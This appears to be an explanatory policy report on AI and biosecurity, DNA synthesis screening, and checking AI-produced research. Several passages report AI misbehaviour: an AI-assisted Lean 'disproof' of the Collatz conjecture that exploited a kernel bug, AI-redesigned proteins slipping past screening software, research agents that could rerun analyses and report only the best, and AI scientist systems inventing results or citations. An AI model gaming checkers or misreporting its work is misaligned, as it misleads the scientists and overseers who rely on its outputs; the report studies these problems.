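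Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before it came out, went further, telling The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disagrees. Gounder (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic report* as arguing that all the pathogens in question already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Work at a military institute proves little either, because the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other signs that the country has an active weapons programme. Hiding one's identity might indicate such a programme, but it might also mean that a scientist wanted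 the best tool available and lived in a country without access to it. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases could have this innocent explanation.

Anthropic's best reply is that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Honest researchers and a plausible medical purpose therefore don't rule out a weapons programme, but they aren't evidence of one either, because nearly all legitimate research has both. Koblentz is right that the published evidence does not support Weber's description. Outsiders can't take the question much further because Anthropic withheld the details they would need.

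The users in the two toxin cases also lost access because of where they were, not what they asked. A researcher in Boston who asked Claude the same questions about venom might well have kept access.

### Who can enforce a voluntary promise

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases. But he objected that its efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires anyone to evaluate advanced models for biological risks of national importance. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from May 2025, had already pointed out that safety plans like Anthropic's were voluntary.

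Anthropic's later conduct supports this objection. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on. That may be true, but it was just as true when the company made the promise. Anthropic kept its biology safeguards, however, and in June made them much stricter, at some cost to its business.

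In some places, these commitments are no longer entirely voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test for serious risks and reduce them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, although they still choose their own thresholds. No outside body has the power to say that a company has set its threshold too high or tested its model badly.

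*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the US government to review new models and set standards, perhaps through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies now consult federal officials about risks only if they choose to. The article also cites a survey of more than 100 national-security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would within two to three years. The survey is better evidence of concern than of danger. But government review would be useful even if the experts are too pessimistic, because it could also find that a company was blocking too much.

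### Other models remain available

The chikungunya case shows how easily users can switch to another company's model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to control. Their developers can't watch private conversations, ban a user or take the model back.

The safeguards still have some value. Open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, so restricting the strongest models keeps their abilities from malicious users for a while. The value of this delay depends on how governments and companies use it. They could, for example, strengthen protections that work whichever model a person used, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

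Besides chatbots, developers build biological design models, which they train on DNA or protein sequences and use to propose new molecules. The main safeguard for these models is to leave sensitive data out of their training. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built its genetic model Evo 2, it left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) mentions that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological training data. Bettelheim and Owens explain that experts worry most about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. The same data could help vaccine designers, so a general ban would hinder their work. Withholding data also depends on developers choosing to do it, and many release new biological models without even a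 basic safety assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI systems may increasingly help people rebuild abilities that a developer left out. Controls make most sense for dangerous data that nobody has published yet, because a laboratory can still decide who gets it.

### The cost to honest researchers

Dangerous requests are probably very rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose users have a million conversations about biology, ten of them dangerous. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop about 10,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the conversations it stopped would be dangerous. Anthropic could set the classifier to flag fewer conversations, but it would then probably miss more of the dangerous ones.

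The harm from a false alarm is usually small, since the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. It is larger for a drug developer who needs the strongest model every day, and patients may eventually suffer too, as they did from the drug lag. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A catastrophe could do far more harm than this friction, so starting with a strict block was reasonable for a model as capable as Fable 5, provided that Anthropic kept narrowing it.

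Vetting users reduces the problem because a company can relax the classifier for people it has checked. Vetting suits large organisations best. Amgen has staff who can document its security procedures and its controls on insiders, while a university group of five may have nobody to do this. OpenAI's special access scheme is also limited to institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve can't use its models legitimately, even if they work on diseases that mostly affect those countries.

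Each company also decides for itself who counts as a legitimate scientist. A shared vetting scheme, perhaps run by a public body and accepted by several developers, would spare small laboratories repeated applications and give rejected applicants somewhere to appeal. It would also need to recheck people periodically, because a researcher's employer and intentions can change after approval.

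## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A user blocked by one AI company can switch to another company's model. But a design for a virus or toxin is only a text file until someone turns it into DNA or RNA, and most laboratories buy their DNA and RNA from specialist suppliers. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before making the material. In November 2026 the United States issued a policy that will make this screening a condition of federal research funding.

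### Why check at this point

A supplier receives the same string of letters whether the customer got it from a chatbot, a biological design model or a textbook. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital sequence into a molecule that living cells can copy. It is also a practical place because there are only several hundred known suppliers worldwide.

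Screening orders does not stop someone from collecting a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a laboratory. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers can also alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

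Some sceptics go further and call screening requirements largely performative. They argue that universities already supervise risky research, and that making a virus takes practical skills that suppliers can't provide. The laboratory trial with novices supports the second point but offers little evidence about people with training. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, expect the number of people with the necessary skills to grow along with the biotechnology industry.

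### What happens to an order

Suppose an immunologist at a university orders a gene from a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine. Under the new American policy, the order would go through roughly these steps:

1. Sequence check: software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In this case it finds a match.
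2. Customer check: the supplier confirms who the immunologist is, as it must for every customer. Because of the match, it also asks for evidence of a legitimate need, such as earlier publications.
3. Review: an expert decides whether the match is real and whether the explanation makes sense. A purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job would be a warning sign, and so would an unusual method of payment.
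4. Report: the screening service tells federal authorities, such as the FBI, about the match. The supplier also reports any concern it can't resolve.
5. Record: the supplier keeps the details for at least eight years. The government first recommended this period in 2010 because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges under a federal law on biological weapons.

The immunologist should get the gene, perhaps after a few days' delay.

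The customer check partly depends on the sequence check, because suppliers usually look closely at a customer's purpose only after the software has flagged a sequence. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, the buyer needs only a believable identity to get it.

### Two decades of voluntary checks

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called the work a warning about what terrorists might do. Some suppliers had already started checking orders. Blue Heron Biotech was one of the first. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens.

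In 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison, although making the virus was then extremely difficult. The law defined the virus as anything sharing more than 85% of its gene sequence, which arguably included the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a serious crime, and a federal advisory board asked Congress to repeal the provision.

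The same board recommended in December 2006 that the government set common screening standards and require federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that met them. Earlier that year, a *Guardian* reporter had used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, for delivery to a house in London. The government nevertheless preferred voluntary guidance, which it published in 2010, partly because guidance would be easier to revise than a law. The funding condition the board recommended will take full effect in October 2027.

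Suppliers meanwhile wrote their own rules. Most wanted an expert to examine every suspicious match, but in 2009 two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They dropped the idea within months after criticism. That November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to screen both orders and customers and to have people review matches.

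Voluntary screening worked fairly well among the big suppliers. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance was widespread. But Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, say that smaller suppliers were still inconsistent in 2024.

A test that year suggested that screening was weak even at the large suppliers. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers, and 36 were willing to provide DNA from which a laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium replied that the suppliers knew the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories and had screened them correctly. That is a fair objection to the claim that anyone could have bought the material, but it also means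 that a customer's affiliation with a respected institution can count for a lot in screening.

### The 2024 framework and the order that ended it

In October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. Under the resulting framework, published in 2024, suppliers would have to detect dangerous stretches of 200 nucleotides (the individual letters of DNA or RNA) from April 26, 2025, and stretches of 50 from October 13, 2026.

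Suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to compliance (2025), they could choose commercial, open-source or in-house software, applying standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where these existed. NIST was supposed to write specifications for good screening but had not produced them when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

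On May 5, 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and add enforcement. It also asked for a plan to extend screening to research without federal funding. The replacement arrived 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

In the meantime, the rules were unclear. Epstein and colleagues reported in June 2026 that researchers disagreed about whether voluntary guidance from 2023 still applied. The EU also did not finish its preparations for the AI Act on time, but it kept existing medical-device rules in force while companies waited. The United States should have left the 2024 framework in place until the new policy was ready. Suppliers would then have had to look for 50-nucleotide stretches a year before the new policy takes full effect.

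### The policy of November 2026

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main terms of the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has verified.

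| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length screened | Stretches of 200 nucleotides | Stretches of 200, then 50 from October 2026 | Orders of 50 or more |
| Who confirms that the screening works | Nobody | The supplier | NIST |
| How long suppliers keep records | 8 years | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Recipients of federal research funding | Recipients of federal research funding |

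The largest improvement is independent testing, in which NIST will try to get dangerous orders past both screeners and suppliers. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of approved suppliers, so researchers won't have to judge a supplier's software.

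The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The 2024 framework dealt with who could buy one. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, though the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. But Gronvall notes that these requirements apply only to new machines, and many older ones are already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it.

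Penalties fall mainly on the buyer. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. A false statement about compliance could also lead to a claim under the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to block unapproved suppliers in their purchasing systems, which is easier than training every scientist. Esvelt welcomes the policy but says it will still create a great deal of work for biosafety staff.

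The schedule is a weak point. The government plans to phase in the requirements over 340 days, but NIST must first write standards and verify screeners, and its duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much so quickly. If NIST falls behind, the government may have to choose between postponing the rules and leaving scientists with too few approved suppliers. The EU faced a similar choice when its technical standards were late.

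### Screening against proteins that AI has redesigned

Screening software has mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI can now design proteins that differ from any known sequence but might work in the same way as a dangerous one. A team led by Microsoft scientists tested whether the software would recognise such proteins and published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

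In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that existing software could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and measured how often the software flagged them. After developers updated the software, it missed only about 3% of the variants the researchers thought most likely to still work.

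The researchers predicted which proteins would work but didn't make them, so the results measure how well the software recognises suspicious designs, not how many usable toxins someone could obtain. The team included employees of DNA suppliers and screening companies, which helped it fix the problem quickly. But these companies have an interest in showing that updated screening works, so NIST's independent tests will be useful.

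The Tech (2025) reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues brought early results to a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, advised them not to distribute the paper. The researchers worked with suppliers on the update and published nearly two years later. They left the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that vets people who request access.

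This seems a good compromise, because suppliers could fix their software before most people heard about the weakness, and qualified outsiders can still check the findings. But two years is a long time to leave a weakness unannounced, and suppliers outside the group may not have known they needed the update.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) concluded that updated software still works against widely used AI design tools, but will become less effective as those tools improve. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence does, whether or not it resembles anything known, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. No such system is ready for everyday use. Until one is, customer checks will matter more, because they don't depend on recognising the design.

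### Buyers without federal funding

The new policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. That figure understates how serious the gap is, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to buy DNA with federal funds.

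The policy could still restrict such a person indirectly, because a supplier that has to screen orders from universities may find it simplest to screen every order. But it isn't required to, and a supplier with only private customers can avoid the cost of screening. NIH's gene-splicing guidelines had the same limit in 1976, when there were few biotechnology companies, compared with thousands now.

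Researchers need the public list of approved suppliers, but outsiders can also use it to guess which suppliers may not be screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) argue in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which supplier might let an order through. A screening rule that covered every supplier would mostly remove this conflict.

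Two bills in Congress would require screening. One is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want sequences of concern. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences. Franz (2026) adds in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* that the bill provides for audits and for tests in which people try to defeat the screening.

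The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows it with the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine the two bills. In NTI's version, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

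Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on synthesis screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. None of these actions is a law requiring private suppliers to screen orders.

The main argument for a law is that it would last, whereas a future president could withdraw the 2026 policy as easily as Trump withdrew the 2024 framework. The usual argument against a law is that Congress is slow to correct mistakes, as it was with the smallpox provision of 2004. Leaving the technical details to the Commerce Department and NIST would reduce that risk if Congress funded the work.

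Support for a law is unusually broad. On June 3, 2026, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

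The AI companies have a reason to prefer this safeguard, because DNA suppliers would do much of the work. If suppliers reliably stop dangerous orders, AI companies may face less pressure to restrict their models. The DNA companies' support is better evidence that screening is worthwhile, since they would have to do it. But they also have a commercial interest, because many of them already pay for screening and would like their competitors to pay too.

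### Britain and the European Union

DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, is similar to the American guidance of 2023. Customers should tell the supplier when an order contains a sequence of concern, and suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months. Both should keep records of orders containing these sequences for at least three years. The guidance is voluntary, and Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

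The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027, so it could bind private suppliers before American law does.

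The proposal fills the gap in the American policy, but like the AI Act's high-risk duties, it relies on authorities in 27 countries. A shared set of tests would help. The International Organization for Standardization already has a standard for screening double-stranded DNA down to 50 base pairs. If American and European regulators accepted the same certificate, suppliers would have to show compliance only once.

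### False alarms and cost

Many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, so an order that matches a dangerous organism's DNA is often harmless. Screening for shorter stretches makes false alarms more likely because they are less distinctive. Experts have to examine the matches, and this review makes up a larger share of suppliers' costs now that synthetic DNA is cheaper.

For example, a supplier might fill 20,000 orders a month and pay experts $80 an hour to review matches, at half an hour each.

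| Share of orders flagged | Hours of review a month | Cost spread over all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $0.40 per order |
| 5% | 500 | $2.00 per order |

Even the higher figure would add little to the price of a whole gene, which might cost $100. But it could add a third to a $6 order for a short piece of DNA. This helps explain why the government's 2010 guidance left out short, single-stranded pieces, which the government also thought were harder to turn into a pathogen.

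A better list of sequences can reduce false alarms. Earlier American guidance covered every sequence unique to a regulated pathogen, including harmless genes. The final version of the 2024 framework covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower scope spares many researchers a pointless check, but it could miss a gene whose harmful role nobody has discovered.

Free software also helps. IBBIS offers an open-source screening program, and SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, offers an automatic one that encrypts both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences. Companies can therefore use it without revealing trade secrets, and nobody can extract the list from it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that free screening could persuade governments to regulate if they fear putting their own companies at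 a disadvantage. Screening would still cost money, because someone has to review the matches and deal with the customers.

Strict rules could favour the largest suppliers, which can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins suggest publicly available NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small supplier could hire a verified screener instead of building its own system. The 2026 policy allows this.

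### Suppliers who don't screen

A customer turned away by one supplier can try another, possibly in a different country. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but many work in countries whose governments have never considered the subject, so no law requires them to screen and competition discourages it.

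American rules can influence some foreign suppliers because the United States buys around 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A foreign company that wants federally funded customers will have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since a supplier that screens orders from one country will often screen orders from others. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese suppliers, already belong to the IGSC, although China has no national guidance on screening.

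That estimate assumes a law covering private buyers, which the United States doesn't have. It also assumes that suppliers apply the same checks to everyone, but a company facing price pressure could keep a cheaper, unscreened service for customers elsewhere. To prevent this, the government could approve a supplier only if it screened all its orders worldwide. NTI notes that the 2026 policy only encourages suppliers to do so.

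## Research results produced by AI: computer-checked proofs and automated experiments

Screening DNA orders can identify dangerous material, but it doesn't show whether the research behind an order is sound. Scientists rely mainly on one another to find mistakes, but AI systems can now produce results faster than anyone can read them. The problem is smallest in mathematics, where a computer can check a whole proof.

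### How Lean checks a proof

Formal verification means checking a proof line by line with a small, trusted computer program. The best-known system is Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes both a theorem and its proof as code. Most of Lean is software that helps people write proofs. Trust in a finished proof depends on the kernel, a much smaller program that rejects the proof unless every step follows, by fixed rules, from a definition, an earlier theorem or one of a few basic axioms.

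A reader of a computer-checked proof doesn't have to trust its author, but does have to check for shortcuts. Lean lets authors leave a step unproved by writing "sorry", or add their own axioms. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

Bugs in the kernel are harder to detect. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the Lean team posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The false proof had also passed an old copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, because that copy had a different bug. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had read about the nanoda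 bug.

De Moura still thinks a second checker is a good defence if users keep both programs up to date. That seems right, but an AI system that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted may find bugs that no mathematician would have run into.

### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the code, but someone still has to check that this is the theorem the author meant. Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. For example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the code treats both as natural numbers. A badly written theorem can also be true for an uninteresting reason. Any statement about all numbers that are both above 10 and below 5 is true, because there are no such numbers.

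Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof. The statement and its definitions may fit on a few pages, while the proof may run to many thousands of lines.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a Lean proof may not match the written proof it is supposed to confirm. They give several examples of AI mistranslation, including OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A mismatch matters to readers who want to learn from the written proof, which could contain an error that the Lean proof avoids. But it doesn't undermine the theorem as long as the formal statement is right, because a theorem needs only one valid proof.

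Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns a machine that has to translate every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from reading one short statement carefully. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

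On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver gets a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and must determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies them all. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm would need at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so the time would still grow exponentially with the number of switches.

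In OpenAI's algorithm, the value corresponding to *c* is roughly (log log *n*)/√(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows and so eventually falls below any fixed positive value. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower version of the algorithm, with (log log *n*)<sup>2</sup> in the numerator. That value also shrinks towards zero, so the slower version refutes the hypothesis too.

Nobody can test the algorithm by running it, so the proof is the only evidence that it works as described. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the faster running time tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

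Computer scientists accepted the result quickly. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume now" that the hypothesis was false. By then, Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that were easier to follow. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simpler proof.

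Without computer checking, a serious error in a proof can go unnoticed for a long time. László Babai announced a celebrated algorithm for comparing networks in 2015, and experts studied his argument for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious mistake in it. Babai repaired it within days.

Novaknown is more sceptical in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic's models wrote the company's Lean proof, and other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed paper. OpenAI recruited three experts, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, to examine its proof, but they had not given a verdict by late November. Novaknown says that neither company named a person who had compared its formal statement with its paper.

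Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. This is the check that people have to do, and it took Szeider about a day.

A better objection was that both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers describe something closer to an ordinary computer. The choice matters because every puzzle would be easy on a machine defined to do unlimited work in one step. In November Carlos Toledo, a volunteer, reported further Lean checks that connect the two kinds of machine, though AI agents wrote them and some of the steps are still in prose rather than Lean.

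The experts' review is still useful because people can learn little from a proof even when it is correct. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt told *Scientific American* that nobody yet understood the papers well enough to judge them. The simpler proofs will probably help mathematicians understand the results more than another check of the originals would.

Most AI results get far less attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, describes 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI's authors have retracted them. Xena adds that nobody has systematically tested the Lean code in this collection in the ways AI-written Lean code needs, so "checked in Lean" is not yet enough by itself.

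### Why experiments are harder to check

No program can check an experiment the way it can check a proof, because the result depends on things outside the computer, such as whether a sample was pure. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, think this is why the strongest claims for autonomous discovery come from mathematics and computing. As of July 2026, they knew of no AI system that had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help.

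*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes an apparent counterexample, a robot called Adam that King's team built to study what certain yeast genes do. Adam proposed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to test them, and produced new findings, reported in 2009. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since people had chosen Adam's narrow subject and confirmed its conclusions with their own experiments.

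A more recent laboratory, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, announced its results without that confirmation. It reported in 2023 that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought at least two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than the software assumed.

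A correction published in 2026 describes the compounds as new to the prediction platform, not to science, and removes one that had been in the training data. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that all of this could have happened without any fault in the robots. The laboratory treated its software's output as a discovery before anyone had checked it independently.

### More hypotheses, more false findings

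Even flawless experiments produce false findings by chance, and the share of findings that are false depends heavily on which ideas scientists choose to test. Suppose tests detect 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly support 5% of false ones, which are common standards in many fields.

| | 1,000 hypotheses, 10% true | 10,000 hypotheses, 1% true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 100 | 100 |
| False hypotheses | 900 | 9,900 |
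| True hypotheses the tests support | 80 | 80 |
| False hypotheses the tests support | 45 | 495 |
| Share of supported hypotheses that are true | 80 of 125, or 64% | 80 of 575, or 14% |

John Ioannidis used similar arithmetic in 2005 to argue that most published findings are false, so the problem is much older than AI research agents. Agents could worsen it by making tests so easy to run that scientists try thousands of unlikely ideas, or reduce it by proposing more plausible ones. If 10% of the 10,000 hypotheses were true, the share of true findings would be 64% again, but scientists would still have 450 false findings to identify, compared with 45.

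Trying several analyses and reporting only the best one also makes false findings more common. If an agent makes five independent attempts to support each hypothesis, the chance that a false hypothesis passes rises from 5% to 23%. At most a third of the findings in the first column would then be true. Human researchers do this too, but an agent can make the extra attempts in minutes, and nobody will know about them unless it keeps a record.

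### How often research agents are wrong

Kosmos is an AI agent that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours at a time. Its developers asked scientists to assess 102 statements from three of its reports and published the results in November 2025.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| Claims about existing literature | 23 of 28 (82%) |
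| Conclusions that combined several pieces of evidence | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79%) |

The agent was least reliable in its conclusions, the part a busy reader is most likely to remember. The test covered only 19 conclusions, so their true reliability could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 80%. The developers ran the test themselves, but the result is fairly believable because it is unflattering to them.

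Joeran Beel and colleagues tested an earlier system, Sakana's AI Scientist, in early 2025. Five of its 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Its papers cited a median of five sources, and some contained invented results or placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". Current agents are much better, so neither study is a good guide to how often they make mistakes, though the types of mistake may change less. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) is about misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents. Readers can easily miss such an error because the number is real and only its placement is wrong.

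Google has built a tool to look for errors in AI-written papers. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes an automated audit of a paper's integrity and a prototype agent that attaches a chain of evidence to what it writes. Automated audits will probably be necessary given the volume of AI-written papers, but they need testing on papers with deliberately planted errors.

### Peer review

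Peer review depends on volunteers, and the number of papers is growing faster than the time they have to review them. In a study published in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues analysed about two million papers posted online before peer review. They estimated that scientists who started using language models then posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. Complex, polished writing, once a sign of a better paper, had become a sign of a worse one among papers written with AI help, so reviewers have lost a quick way to decide which papers deserve their time.

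The pressure is particularly visible at AI conferences. Submissions to ICLR, one of the largest, rose from about 11,600 for its 2025 meeting to about 19,500 for 2026, and the 2026 papers needed nearly 76,000 reviews. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21% of those reviews were entirely AI-written. GPTZero, another detection company, scanned 4,841 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found about 100 invented citations in around 50 of them, all of which had already passed review. Both companies benefit from alarming results, but anyone can check GPTZero's finding by looking up the cited papers.

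Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, worry that false results in the literature can become training data for later models, which may then repeat them as established knowledge. If reviewers also use the same few models to judge papers, they may favour work that resembles past research.

AI can also help reviewers. In a randomised experiment with more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system sent some reviewers private suggestions, such as making a vague criticism more specific. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. Reviewers still made the judgements themselves, which is much safer than letting AI write the reviews.

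### Records of every step

Most proposals for making research agents trustworthy begin with a complete record of what the agent did. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want the record to cover the plan, every tool use, the data and model versions, each human approval and any test results. It should also include the instructions and sources in the model's context. Some instruments produce so much data that software discards most of it immediately, so the record has to include what the software removed and why.

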